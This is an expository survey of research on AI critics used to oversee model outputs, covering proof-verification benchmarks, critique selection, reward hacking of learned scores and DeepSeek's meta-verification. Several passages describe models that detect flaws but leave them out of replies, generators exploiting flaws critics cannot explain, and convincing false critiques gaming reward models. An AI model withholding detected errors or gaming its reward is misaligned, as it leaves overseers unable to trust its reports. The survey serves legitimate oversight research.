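In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 11 newer models in July 2026. The test contains 888 undergraduate- and doctoral-level proofs written by language models. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from slips that a small correction would fix. This avoids ambiguity over which error counts as the first, since the earliest mistake in a proof may be harmless.

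The models had to judge whether each proof was valid and explain why. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared their explanations with the experts' annotations, and its decisions agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time. The table shows results for six of the models, in percent.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
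| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |

Across all 11 models, the share of invalid proofs rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when a rejection counted only if its reasons were sound. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the invalid proofs, but when it rejected one, its reasons failed the check only 8% of the time. GPT-5.5 would therefore find more invalid proofs, but an objection from Claude Opus 4.8 would be more trustworthy.

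In 94 of the 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected in the error analysis, it had treated something minor as a real error, such as a step that mathematicians conventionally omit or an unusual choice of notation. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs. Two thirds of these contained reasoning errors such as unjustified leaps, and another 22% had structural errors such as an incomplete argument. Structural errors account for only 2 of the 94 failures in GPT-5.5's own proofs, so it can evidently miss errors in other proofs that it rarely makes itself.

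Kong and colleagues also compared models' skill at writing proofs with their skill at checking them, using 31 doctoral-level problems. Models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more invalid proofs for sound reasons, with a rank correlation of 0.78. They also tended to reject more valid proofs, so their overall verification score was hardly better.

All these scores probably underestimate performance on ordinary proofs. The team kept only proofs on which a smaller model gave inconsistent verdicts across repeated checks, which removed the easy cases.

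### Generator, discriminator and critic on one scale

When a critic calls a bad answer flawed but names the wrong flaw, it may have guessed, or it may have detected something it failed to put into words. To study the second possibility, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of the same model: writing answers (G), telling good answers from bad ones (D, for discrimination) and writing critiques (C).

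These abilities have no common unit, since one produces answers, one a score and one a text. Saunders and colleagues therefore measured all three by the quality of the answer that each leads to:

- **G** is the average quality of a single answer from the model.
- **D** is the average quality when the model writes two answers and its own score for whether an answer has flaws decides which one to keep.
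- **C** is the average quality when the model writes two answers and one critique of each. A person rates how severe each criticized flaw is, counting invalid critiques as the least severe, and keeps the answer with the milder critique.

Keeping the better of two answers is best-of-N with N = 2. It also compares answers to the same question, so a model can't look good at discrimination just by telling hard questions from easy ones.

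The arithmetic is simple when answers are either right or wrong. Suppose the generator is right with probability *p*. Both answers are right with probability *p*², and exactly one is right with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If the selection method picks the right answer from such a mixed pair with probability *q*, the final accuracy is

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*.

For a coin toss, *q* = 0.5 and the formula reduces to *p*. With *p* = 0.6, G is 60%, and perfect selection would give 84%. If the model's score picks the right answer in 90% of mixed pairs, D is 79.2%. If its critiques lead a person to the right answer in 70% of mixed pairs, C is 69.6%, and the gap between C and D is 9.6 points. A positive gap means that the model can tell good answers from bad ones better than a person can with its critiques.

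Saunders and colleagues measured the gap on summaries, where labelers judged quality, and on artificial tasks, where a program could check both answers and critiques. D and C were consistently higher than G, except on tasks that a model could not do at all. D was higher than C for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a critique names a condition that the proposed solution violates. C was higher than D for addition and for RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, which means that the critiques selected better answers than the model's own score did.

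Larger models wrote better critiques of their own summaries, even though labelers found fewer flaws in those summaries. Their discrimination also improved, and the gap between discrimination and critique stayed roughly constant for summaries. The gap may have shrunk as models grew on most of the artificial tasks, but RACE showed the opposite trend. The team was unsure whether the gap can close in general.

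The negative gaps partly reflect how the team defined C. A person or a program checks every critique, so the critic gets credit for lucky guesses. A critic that can't locate the error can still object to some digit, and if that digit happens to be wrong, the check confirms the objection and the selection improves. The discriminator gets no such help. Saunders and colleagues suspect that D would exceed C on these tasks if the model had to judge its own critiques, but they didn't test this. For summaries, D exceeded C despite C's advantage, which strengthens the evidence for a real gap there. Showing the labelers eight critiques instead of one narrowed the gap but did not seem to close it.

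Other parts of the setup may make the gap look larger than it is. The discriminator could use writing style to predict that a summary is likely to have flaws, without detecting any specific flaw that a critique could report. The labelers' judgments are also an imperfect standard, since the same study found that labelers overlook flaws.

Another test partly avoided that problem by using pairs of summaries written by people, one honest and one deliberately misleading. The model identified the honest summary more reliably by scoring each summary directly for flaws than by rating its own critiques of them. Generating more critiques and using the highest-rated one improved accuracy, but it leveled off below that of direct scoring. The ratings may have favored nitpicks, because the model had learned to judge whether a critique was helpful, not how severe the flaw was.

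### What later models show

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. McAleese and colleagues attempted it in 2024 by training classifiers to predict whether a contractor had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of programs on which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A classifier that misses so much can't measure everything a model can detect, so the team left measuring the gap to future work.

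The benchmark results above don't measure the gap, because a model that gives the right verdict for the wrong reason may be guessing. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests only discrimination, in this case whether models notice flaws planted in the design of machine-learning experiments. Frontier models missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended on the order in which they saw the designs.

Some researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, to look for errors that the model detects but doesn't report. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. With Qwen2.5-3B, the probe ranked a wrong solution as more suspect than a correct one about 95% of the time. The model's stated confidence barely differed, averaging 4.55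 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

Most of the probe's signal may come from the difficulty of the problem, so the gap between detecting errors and reporting them may be smaller than it looks. Using the probe to choose among 12 solutions to the same problem gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the probe did slightly worse than chance. By the best-of-N standard of Saunders and colleagues, these probes detect very little. They also don't show where the error is.

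A model's output probabilities sometimes contain information that its answer leaves out. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time, but it tended to give "yes" a higher probability relative to "no" when the conclusion was valid. Moving the cutoff between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the model's internals. The best-of-2 comparison is less exposed to a badly placed cutoff because it ranks two answers by their scores and needs no cutoff.

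A model may also notice a flaw while reasoning but leave it out of its reply. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) gave 11 models shopping and reading requests with a faulty premise, such as one for a pocket-sized item that could hold a half-gallon water jug. In one published case, Qwen3.5-Plus correctly identified a contradiction while reasoning but did not mention it in its reply. On a sample of 400 pairs of requests, the models pointed out 49% of the faulty premises and objected to only 0.55% of sound requests. The flaws were in users' requests, and nobody had asked the models to look for them, so a critic with explicit instructions may well behave differently.

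### What unreported flaws mean for oversight

Unreported flaws lower a critic's recall, and training can make them more common. If a generator is rewarded when the critic raises no valid objection, it has no incentive to avoid flaws the critic can't explain. Saunders and colleagues therefore argue that critiques should at least keep up with generation, so that C is no lower than G. Otherwise the model may be able to write better answers than the training signal can reward. A more ambitious goal is to raise C to D, so that people could learn what is wrong with every answer the model can recognize as poor.

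If a model rates an answer as probably flawed but produces no convincing critique, its score can still serve as a warning, and the evaluator can spend more time on the answer or pass it to an expert. The score is only a hint, since it may reflect only the answer's style.

Another weakness of relying on the score alone is that a discriminator learns from people's labels, including their mistakes. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered yet. Labelers would mark code containing it as safe, and the discriminator would learn to do the same. A critic could still describe the vulnerability in a way that people can confirm. Critiques can therefore reveal flaws that a score would miss, even when the score is better on average.

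When a model detects a flaw but doesn't report it, the remedy depends on the reason. Different instructions or rewards may be enough if the model can describe the flaw but leaves it out. If it can't describe the flaw, further training may not help, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not solve this problem.

Telling these cases apart is hardest on the tasks where oversight matters most, because those tasks lack reliable labels for measuring D. Saunders and colleagues suggest using a difference in expertise instead. Specialists would judge the answers directly, and their labels would define D. People with less knowledge or time would judge the same answers with the help of critiques, which would give C. The gap between D and C would show how much the specialists can see that the critiques don't convey.

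## How does a system choose which critiques to use?

A critic can write many different critiques of the same answer, because a language model picks its words partly at random. Some will name a real flaw, some will repeat that flaw in other words, and some will be false. An evaluator has time to check only a few, so the system needs a way to choose. It can rank the critiques by a trained model's scores or apply a fixed rule. Developers face the same choice when choosing critiques to train the next critic.

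### Ranking by the critic's own score

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues showed model-written critiques to labelers who were looking for flaws in summaries. The model wrote eight critiques of each summary, one at each temperature from 0 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1 and one at 1. Temperature controls how random the text is, with no randomness at 0. The system then removed duplicates and sorted the remaining critiques by helpfulness score, which is the model's own estimate of the chance that a critique is valid and helpful. Labelers saw the list with the scores and could copy any critique into their own review with a click. They edited only 15% of the ones they used.

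The score does contain some information. In the same study, revising a summary with a critique seemed to work better than revising it without one, but only if the critique was the highest-scoring of several.

However, this method removes only duplicates, so a flawless summary still gets a list of criticisms, with a false or trivial one at the top. The model also scores each critique separately, so two descriptions of the same flaw can both rank high and push a different flaw down the list. This does little harm when the labeler has time to read all eight critiques, but more when the answer is a program and each claim takes several minutes to check.

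### Searching for a longer critique

McAleese and colleagues had a different problem with CriticGPT, which left out more naturally occurring bugs than ChatGPT did, partly because reinforcement learning had made it cautious. The team wanted longer critiques that were not padded with false claims. A CriticGPT critique is a series of comments, each about a passage that it quotes from the code, which the team calls a highlight. Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search, makes the critic keep quoting:

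1. The system adds the characters that open a quotation, so the critic has to pick a passage and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the system keeps the best two.
3. The system removes the marker that ends each of these critiques, opens another quotation, and has the critic write four continuations of each. It again keeps the best two.
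4. The search stops after four rounds. The system then looks at every candidate from every round and picks the one with the highest value of

reward score + *λ* × number of highlights.

The first round produces 4 candidates and each of the other three produces 8, for a total of 28. Short critiques from the early rounds remain candidates, so the search doesn't always choose a long one.

The length modifier *λ* sets how much the reward score may fall for each extra highlight. Suppose one critique has two highlights and a reward score of 1.5, and another has five highlights and a score of 0.9. With *λ* = 0.1, the totals are 1.7 and 1.4, so the system chooses the shorter critique. With *λ* = 0.3, they are 2.1 and 2.4, so it chooses the longer one. The reward model learned from raters told to prefer accurate critiques without nitpicks, so doubtful comments tend to lower the score. With a higher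 *λ*, the system chooses critiques that contain more doubtful comments but are more likely to include each real bug.

McAleese and colleagues tried four values of *λ*, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlights. On naturally occurring bugs, more comprehensive critiques also contained more invented problems and nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues used the four-highlight setting for their main results. They also ran the search with ChatGPT as the critic, and its critiques averaged between four and seven highlights. The search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they never reached high precision, so the search can't replace training the critic.

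The team doesn't know which point on the curve is best for RLHF. To find out, they would have to collect a separate set of human ratings and train a separate model for each point, which they considered too expensive. They also used the reward score to choose which answers to review. When they prioritized answers whose critiques scored high, reviewers were more likely to find a problem and the critiques contained fewer false claims.

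Developers can also move a critic along such a curve by changing its training. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026), a critic received a reward of 0.8 for rejecting a wrong answer and 0.6 for approving a correct one. If the critic assigns probability *p* to an answer being correct, its expected reward is 0.8(1 − *p*) for rejecting the answer and 0.6*p* for approving it. Rejecting therefore has the higher expected reward when *p* is below about 0.57. With equal rewards, the threshold would be 0.5. As expected, the critic approved fewer of the correct answers, but a larger share of its approvals were right. However, each new balance requires another training run, whereas developers can change *λ* at any time.

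### When a critique is worth showing

The best balance depends on how much a true critique saves and how much a false one costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, express this as a formula for the code reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. They want the reviewer to report findings that maximize

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

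This formula implies a rule for each critique. Let *p* be the chance that the critique is right, *S* the cost it saves if it is right, *V* the cost of checking it, and *F* the further cost of a false alarm. Hiding the critique has a value of zero, so the system should show it when

*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0.

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *p*(*S* + *F*) > *V* + *F*, or

*p* > (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*).

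Suppose a programmer needs 5 minutes to check a critique, and a false alarm wastes another 10 because the programmer changes code that was fine. If the bug would take an hour to deal with later, the critique is worth showing when its probability of being correct is above 15/70, or about 0.21, so a critique that is probably wrong can still be worth showing. If the bug would take only 10 minutes, the threshold is 15/20, or 0.75.

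A bug that would waste less than 5 minutes has a threshold above 1, so the system should hide the critique even if it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues give an example of such a nitpick, a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook, which may not be worth pointing out.

The threshold also explains why one critic may need different settings for different uses. When an automatic check scores a model's code during training, nobody spends time on each objection, so *V* is close to zero and a false alarm usually does little harm. Trębacz and colleagues accept oversensitive checks there. They gave up some recall for precision in the reviewer that programmers use, because people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They can also adjust the balance by instructing the critic to report anything from only the most critical and certain problems to as many findings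 as possible.

The rule would be difficult to apply literally. A critique's helpfulness score can't simply be used as *p*. If only half of past critiques that scored 0.8 were correct, *p* is 0.5, and a critique about a 10-minute bug should stay hidden. The benefit and harm of showing a critique also depend on what else the evaluator sees. A second critique of the same flaw saves nothing, and a tenth false alarm may do more harm than the first if it makes the programmer ignore the reviewer. *S* is hardest to estimate where it matters most, since nobody knows in advance how much damage an undiscovered security hole will do.

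### Filtering critiques for training

When critiques serve as training data, developers can often use information that an evaluator wouldn't have, such as which of two responses people preferred. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, used such labels to train Critic-RM, a reward model that writes a critique before it gives a score. To avoid needing human-written critiques or a stronger model to imitate, they had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write ten critiques of every response and give the response a score from 1 to 10 with each critique.

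The filter keeps a pair of responses only if the response that people preferred has the higher average score. If the preferred response averages 7.1 and the other 6.4, the filter keeps all twenty of the pair's critiques, including any that gave the preferred response a 3. It therefore removes pairs that the model scores wrongly on average, but leaves bad critiques in the pairs it keeps.

A second step selects among the critiques of each remaining response. In one version, the model rates its own critiques from 1 to 10 and keeps the two it rates highest. In another, it reads all ten critiques and writes a summary, which should keep the points that several critiques share and drop occasional mistakes.

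RewardBench tests whether a model prefers the better of two responses. Critic-RM did so 90.5% of the time with ranking and 89.6% with summaries, compared with 86.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same preference data. Accuracy fell without the filter, especially on the harder chat comparisons. However, RewardBench doesn't check the critiques themselves, so these results don't show that the filter selects true ones.

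When Liu, Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM, a critic that scores several responses at once, they discarded every critique whose scores put the wrong response first (*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, 2025). They also discarded questions that all the sampled critiques got right, because the model had little to learn from them. Other filters test whether a critique leads to a better answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a relevance check.

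### What a filter loses when it needs the correct answer

These filters work only where somebody already knows which answer is right or better, which rules out many of the tasks where people most need critiques. They also depend on the quality of the labels. Suppose people preferred a program because they overlooked a security hole. If the model's critiques all point out the hole, the preferred program gets the lower average score, and Critic-RM's filter drops the pair as unreliable. This removes critiques that could have taught the critic to find what people miss.

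Even when the label is correct, comparing a critique with it checks only the verdict, not the reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that critics often choose the right response for a wrong reason, and such critiques pass the filter.

Developers can get more critiques through the filter by showing the critic the right answer. Liu and colleagues did so for some of their training data because the model rarely judged certain questions correctly by itself. The critiques it wrote with this hint sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks, because a critic given the right answer doesn't have to find the flaw. After the first stage of training, the model averaged 68.8 across four benchmarks. Leaving out the critiques written with a hint lowered this to 68.0, and leaving out those written without one lowered it to 67.4. Hints therefore helped, but the model seems to have learned more from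 critiques it wrote without them.

In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) relied entirely on hints. They gave a small model a mathematics problem, a solution to judge and a correct solution, and told it not to mention the correct one. They kept only the critiques whose verdicts were right, and most of these said the solution was wrong. When they used this unbalanced data for reinforcement learning, the critic tended to reject every solution. They fixed this by training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. Filtering for correct verdicts can therefore still bias a critic, because it changes how often each verdict appears in the training data.

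Some filters don't need the correct answer. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes one for reviewers that often reject working programs. When the reviewer rejects a program, it must also propose a fix. The filter runs the original and the fixed program on the benchmark's tests and on additional inputs. If both pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter overturns the rejection.

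This version still used the benchmark's tests, which a real project may not have. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) repeated the experiment with six reviewers and different sources of tests. After filtering, the reviewers wrongly rejected between 8.5% and 9.1% of correct programs, whichever source the filter used. Replacing the hidden tests with only the public examples that came with the task changed the rate by 0.1 percentage points. One likely reason is that much of the filter's effect comes from comparing the two programs. Even with the hidden tests, 39 of the 62 overturned rejections came from running both programs on the same generated inputs.

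However, the filter applies only to objections that come with a fix the computer can run, and the tests used small Python programs. It would have nothing to compare for an objection to a confusing design or a missing explanation.

### Selecting critiques that only look good

Without labels or tests, a system has to rely on a learned score, and the highest-scoring critique is usually not as good as its score suggests. Each score is partly quality and partly error, so choosing the highest one favors critiques with large positive errors, an effect known as the winner's curse. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, then on average half of the top score's lead over the mean score is error. Choosing from more candidates still improves quality in this case, but by less than the scores increase.

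The outcome can be worse if a few candidates score very highly for reasons unrelated to quality. Suppose 2% of a critic's critiques are false but so convincing that the reward model always ranks them first. A critique picked at random has a 2% chance of being one of these. If the candidates are independent, the chance rises to 15% for the best of eight and 43% for the best of 28. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which harder selection no longer raises true quality. Past that point, the predicted reward can keep rising while the real value falls, as *Whether or Where?* (2026) notes when discussing earlier work on reward models.

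A convincing false critique might make an obscure claim about a programming library or describe a small problem as a serious danger. McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT sometimes overstates the severity of problems. In the "/safedir" example, it also warned that opening files in read-only mode could create vulnerabilities. Contractors from the same pool supplied the training ratings and evaluated the final critiques, so a type of false claim that regularly convinces them will raise both the reward score and the measured quality of the critiques.

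None of these studies measured how often selection picks a convincing false critique, but experiments on selecting answers show that the risk is real. Wang and colleagues had two versions of their critic choose the best of several programs or mathematics solutions by the same model. They trained one version only on people's choices and the other also on people's reasons. The table shows the percentage of chosen answers that were correct.

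| Number of candidates | Programs: trained on choices | Programs: trained on choices and reasons | Mathematics: trained on choices | Mathematics: trained on choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 77.1 | 77.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| 2 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 63.7 | 64.9 |
| 4 | 75.8 | 81.0 | 65.5 | 66.8 |
| 8 | 75.0 | 86.0 | 66.0 | 67.6 |

With the critic trained only on choices, selecting from more programs gave slightly worse results than not selecting at all. The same critic helped with mathematics, so success on one kind of task does not guarantee success on another.

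A system can reduce the risk by selecting less strictly. Liu and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a critique's scores would put the right response first. They sampled 32 critiques, kept the ones this model rated highest and added up their scores. The average across the benchmarks was 71.0 with all 32 critiques, 72.8 with the top 16, 72.7 with the top 8 and 71.5 with only the top one. The winner's curse is probably not the only reason for that last drop, since using a single critique also loses the benefit of combining several judgments. The second model was better at discarding poor critiques than at finding the best one.

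A learned score can also stop working when the model it evaluates changes. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) tested critics that chose the best of eight attempts by an AI agent at the same task. On average, a critic trained only on whether earlier attempts had succeeded picked a successful attempt 63.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. It helped when the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did worse than chance with Claude Opus 4.5. A critic that also learned from detailed criteria for judging an attempt picked a successful one 73.8% of the time and helped with both models. Developers who select critiques by a learned score would therefore have to retest the score whenever they replace the critic or the generator.

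## Can a second check tell whether a reported flaw is real?

A learned score rates a critique as a whole, and a convincing but false critique can score well. Meta-verification is more direct because a person or a second model checks whether each reported flaw is real and whether the flaws justify the critique's verdict.

### Full reward for an invented flaw

The need for this check is clearest with mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. An answer key can't show whether such a proof is valid, so developers have experts grade proofs and train a critic to predict the grades. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians grade a sample. A proof scored 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound but had minor errors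 or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal error.

The critic reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws it finds, and ends with a grade. If the expert's grade is *s* and the critic's is *s*′, the critic's reward is

*R*<sub>format</sub> × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|),

where *R*<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't.

Like Critique-RL's reward for correct verdicts, this formula doesn't depend on which flaws the critic reports. If an expert graded a proof 0 because it divides by a quantity that could be zero, a critic that gives the same grade because of an invented arithmetic slip still gets a reward of 1. The problem mainly affects flawed proofs, because inventing a flaw in a correct proof usually leads to a wrong grade, which lowers the critic's reward.

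Checking only that a critique's reasons support its verdict would not solve this. *Judging the Justification*, a 2026 study of critics that compare two responses, gives an example in which two critiques both preferred the better response. One pointed out a conversion error in the worse response. The other accepted the result of that error, "about 5 minutes", as correct and based its preference mostly on presentation. Both critiques scored almost perfectly on whether their reasons supported the verdict. They differed only on whether the reasons were sound and covered the decisive error, which a checker can judge only by going back to the responses.

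### Grading the critiques

Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the critic's analyses as well, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a meta-verifier to predict these grades. The meta-verifier takes the problem, the proof and the analysis as input. It gives the analysis 0 if every reported flaw is wrong and 0.5 if only some are. If all the reported flaws are real, the analysis gets 1, or 0.5 if it is inaccurately worded or the grade it gives the proof doesn't fit the flaws.

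The team then trained the critic with a combined reward,

*R*<sub>format</sub> × *R*<sub>score</sub> × *R*<sub>meta</sub>,

where *R*<sub>score</sub> is the earlier reward for the grade and *R*<sub>meta</sub> is the meta-verifier's rating. The table shows how this changes the reward for a proof with a fatal error, assuming that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Critic's analysis | *R*<sub>score</sub> | *R*<sub>meta</sub> | Combined reward |
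|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 0, names the real error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grade 0, names the real error and an invented one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Grade 0, names only an invented error | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grade 1, reports no errors | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the rewards matters because averaging them would still give the third analysis 0.5. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also multiplies rewards for critics that choose between two responses, so that a critic can't earn a high reward without good reasons. Its reward for the reasons is higher when the critic puts those that match human judgment first.

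On proofs held out from training, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's grades stayed as accurate as before. But the team had trained the critic to raise those ratings, so some of the gain could come from false objections that the meta-verifier regularly accepts. Expert ratings of the new analyses would be stronger evidence.

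Kong and colleagues come closer to an independent test. They trained two versions of a 35-billion-parameter proof critic, one rewarded only for its verdicts and the other also for its reasons. Their meta-verifier had an easier task than DeepSeek's because it could compare the critic's reasons with an expert's annotation of the same proof. On 94 held-out proofs, the first version rejected 67.3% of the invalid ones and the second rejected 72.1%. Both accepted about 66% of the valid proofs. Rewarding good reasons may therefore improve verdicts too, but the test was so small that the difference amounts to a few proofs.

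### What the meta-verifier doesn't check

The meta-verifier checks only the flaws that the critic reports, not the ones it misses. DeepSeek instructs it to accept any analysis that reports no flaws, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Its rating therefore reflects the critic's precision but not its recall. The reward for the grade partly makes up for this, since a critic earns nothing for approving a fatally flawed proof. But a critic that finds only one of three fatal errors can still earn the full reward.

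Like a reward for correct revisions, the combined reward can lead the critic to approve work that it suspects is wrong. Suppose every proof is either correct or fatally flawed, and the critic estimates that this one is correct with probability *p*. Approving it earns *p* on average, because the meta-verifier accepts any approval. Rejecting it earns (1 − *p*)*q*, where *q* is the average rating that the critic's objections would receive if the proof is in fact flawed. Rejecting pays only when

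(1 − *p*)*q* > *p*, or *p* < *q*/(1 + *q*).

When only the grade is rewarded, the threshold is 0.5. If the critic has only a 25% chance of naming the real error, *q* is 0.25 and the threshold falls to 0.2. Training a critic this way would make its objections more trustworthy but its approvals less so. DeepSeek's critic kept its overall grading accuracy, but it could have done so while making fewer false rejections and missing more flaws.

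### Labeling new proofs without experts

As a generator improves, the flaws in its proofs become harder to find, and experts need more time to grade them. Shao and colleagues first helped the experts by showing them several of the critic's analyses of each proof. They then noticed that reviewing the flaws in these analyses was the meta-verifier's task, so they automated the labeling:

1. The critic writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
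2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a flaw *m* times. The analysis counts as confirmed if a majority of these checks uphold it.
3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest grade are confirmed, the proof receives that grade. If no analysis with a reported flaw is confirmed, the proof receives 1. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose *n* = 5, *m* = 3 and *k* = 2, and the five analyses give grades of 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The meta-verifier makes nine checks, three for each analysis that reports a flaw. If all three checks uphold one of the 0 grades and two of the three uphold the other, both grades are confirmed and the proof is labeled 0. If only one 0 grade is confirmed, the proof is discarded or goes to an expert. If none of the three grades below 1 is confirmed, the proof is labeled 1, even though most of the analyses reported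 a flaw.

Analyzing a proof several times catches more real flaws, and checking each reported flaw reduces the false alarms this adds. Suppose the critic has a 30% chance of finding the flaw in a bad proof and a 20% chance of inventing one in a good proof. With 16 independent analyses, at least two will report a flaw in 97% of the bad proofs, but also in 86% of the good ones. If the meta-verifier confirms 90% of real flaws and 10% of invented ones, about 96% of the bad proofs will still have at least two confirmed reports, compared with only 4% of the good ones.

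This calculation assumes the errors are independent. If the critic never notices a certain kind of flaw, more analyses won't find it, and the proof will be labeled 1. Training on that label teaches the critic to approve similar proofs.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced expert grading entirely. The team reports that these labels agreed well with expert judgment but gives no figure. Such agreement can vary a lot with the source of the proofs. In *ProofVerifier* (2026), people reviewed an automatic check of proofs for problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. They agreed with the check on 92% of a sample of proofs from GPT-5 mini but only 62% of a sample from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each sample had about two dozen proofs. The developers accepted the GPT-5 mini batch and rejected the Gemini batch.

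### How the critic trains the generator

DeepSeek's generator starts as a copy of the trained critic and receives the critic's grade as its reward. At first, when asked to write a proof and then judge it, the generator tended to call its proof correct even when the critic easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made this self-assessment part of the reward,

*R*<sub>format</sub> × (0.76*s* + 0.24 × *R*<sub>score</sub> × *R*<sub>meta</sub>),

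where *s* is now the critic's grade for the proof, and the last two terms measure how accurately the generator grades its own work and describes its flaws. A correct proof that the generator recognizes as correct earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the generator describes the flaw accurately and nothing if it claims that the proof is correct. The generator earns most by finding and repairing its errors before it submits the proof.

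The improved generator then writes proofs whose flaws the critic may miss in a single attempt. The team labels these proofs and uses them to train the next critic, starting from a model that combines the skills of writing and critiquing proofs. The team then uses that critic to train the next generator.

For contest problems, the team added a search that began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses per problem. In each round, the generator revised the highest-scoring proofs using some of their analyses. The search stopped after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 of its analyses.

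Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it also earned partial credit on another. Both results were good enough for a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

Experts assigned these grades, so they are better evidence that the critic works than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96. For every fully solved problem, the proof had passed all 64 analyses. On the other problems, the generator usually identified the real flaws in its work. The results don't show how much meta-verification contributed, because the team reports no contest run without it.

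### Is a critique easier to check than to write?

Meta-verification is useful only if checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. In their study of recursive self-critiquing, Wen and colleagues hypothesized more broadly that criticizing a critique is easier than criticizing an answer, that criticizing the second critique is easier still, and so on. If so, people could supervise work far beyond their own ability by judging only the last critique in a chain.

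People in the experiments became more accurate at each level, but they also had more earlier work to draw on. A fair test of the hypothesis is to compare a critique of two critiques with a majority vote among three ordinary critiques, which takes about the same total effort. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Majority of three critiques | One critique of two critiques |
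|---|---|---|
| English reading | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Chinese reading | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| School mathematics | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Reasoning about figures | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 84.9 | 85.9 |

The average gain is 1.6 points, or one question in a set of 64. The team tried a third level of critique on two of the sets, and it beat the best vote of equal effort by 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics. The second check seems to help people slightly more than another ordinary critique would, but the study is too small to establish this.

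The team also tested people on harder questions. Qwen2.5 models wrote the answers and the lower levels of critique. People answering alone did worse than the models. When they judged the models' work, they were more accurate than the level just below them in 10 of 12 comparisons, and the average gain across all 12 was about 4 points. This is some evidence that people can improve on the critiques of a model that outperforms them, although each comparison again used only 64 questions.

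Models gained much less from criticizing their own critiques. The next table shows how often two models correctly answered questions that they often got wrong, depending on whether the two pieces of work they received were right.

| Model and level | Both right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B: critique | 98.4 | 55.5 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B: critique of critiques | 97.1 | 55.7 | 1.6 |
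| Qwen2.5-14B: third level | 98.9 | 52.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B: critique | 64.3 | 42.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B: critique of critiques | 89.8 | 46.5 | 4.8 |
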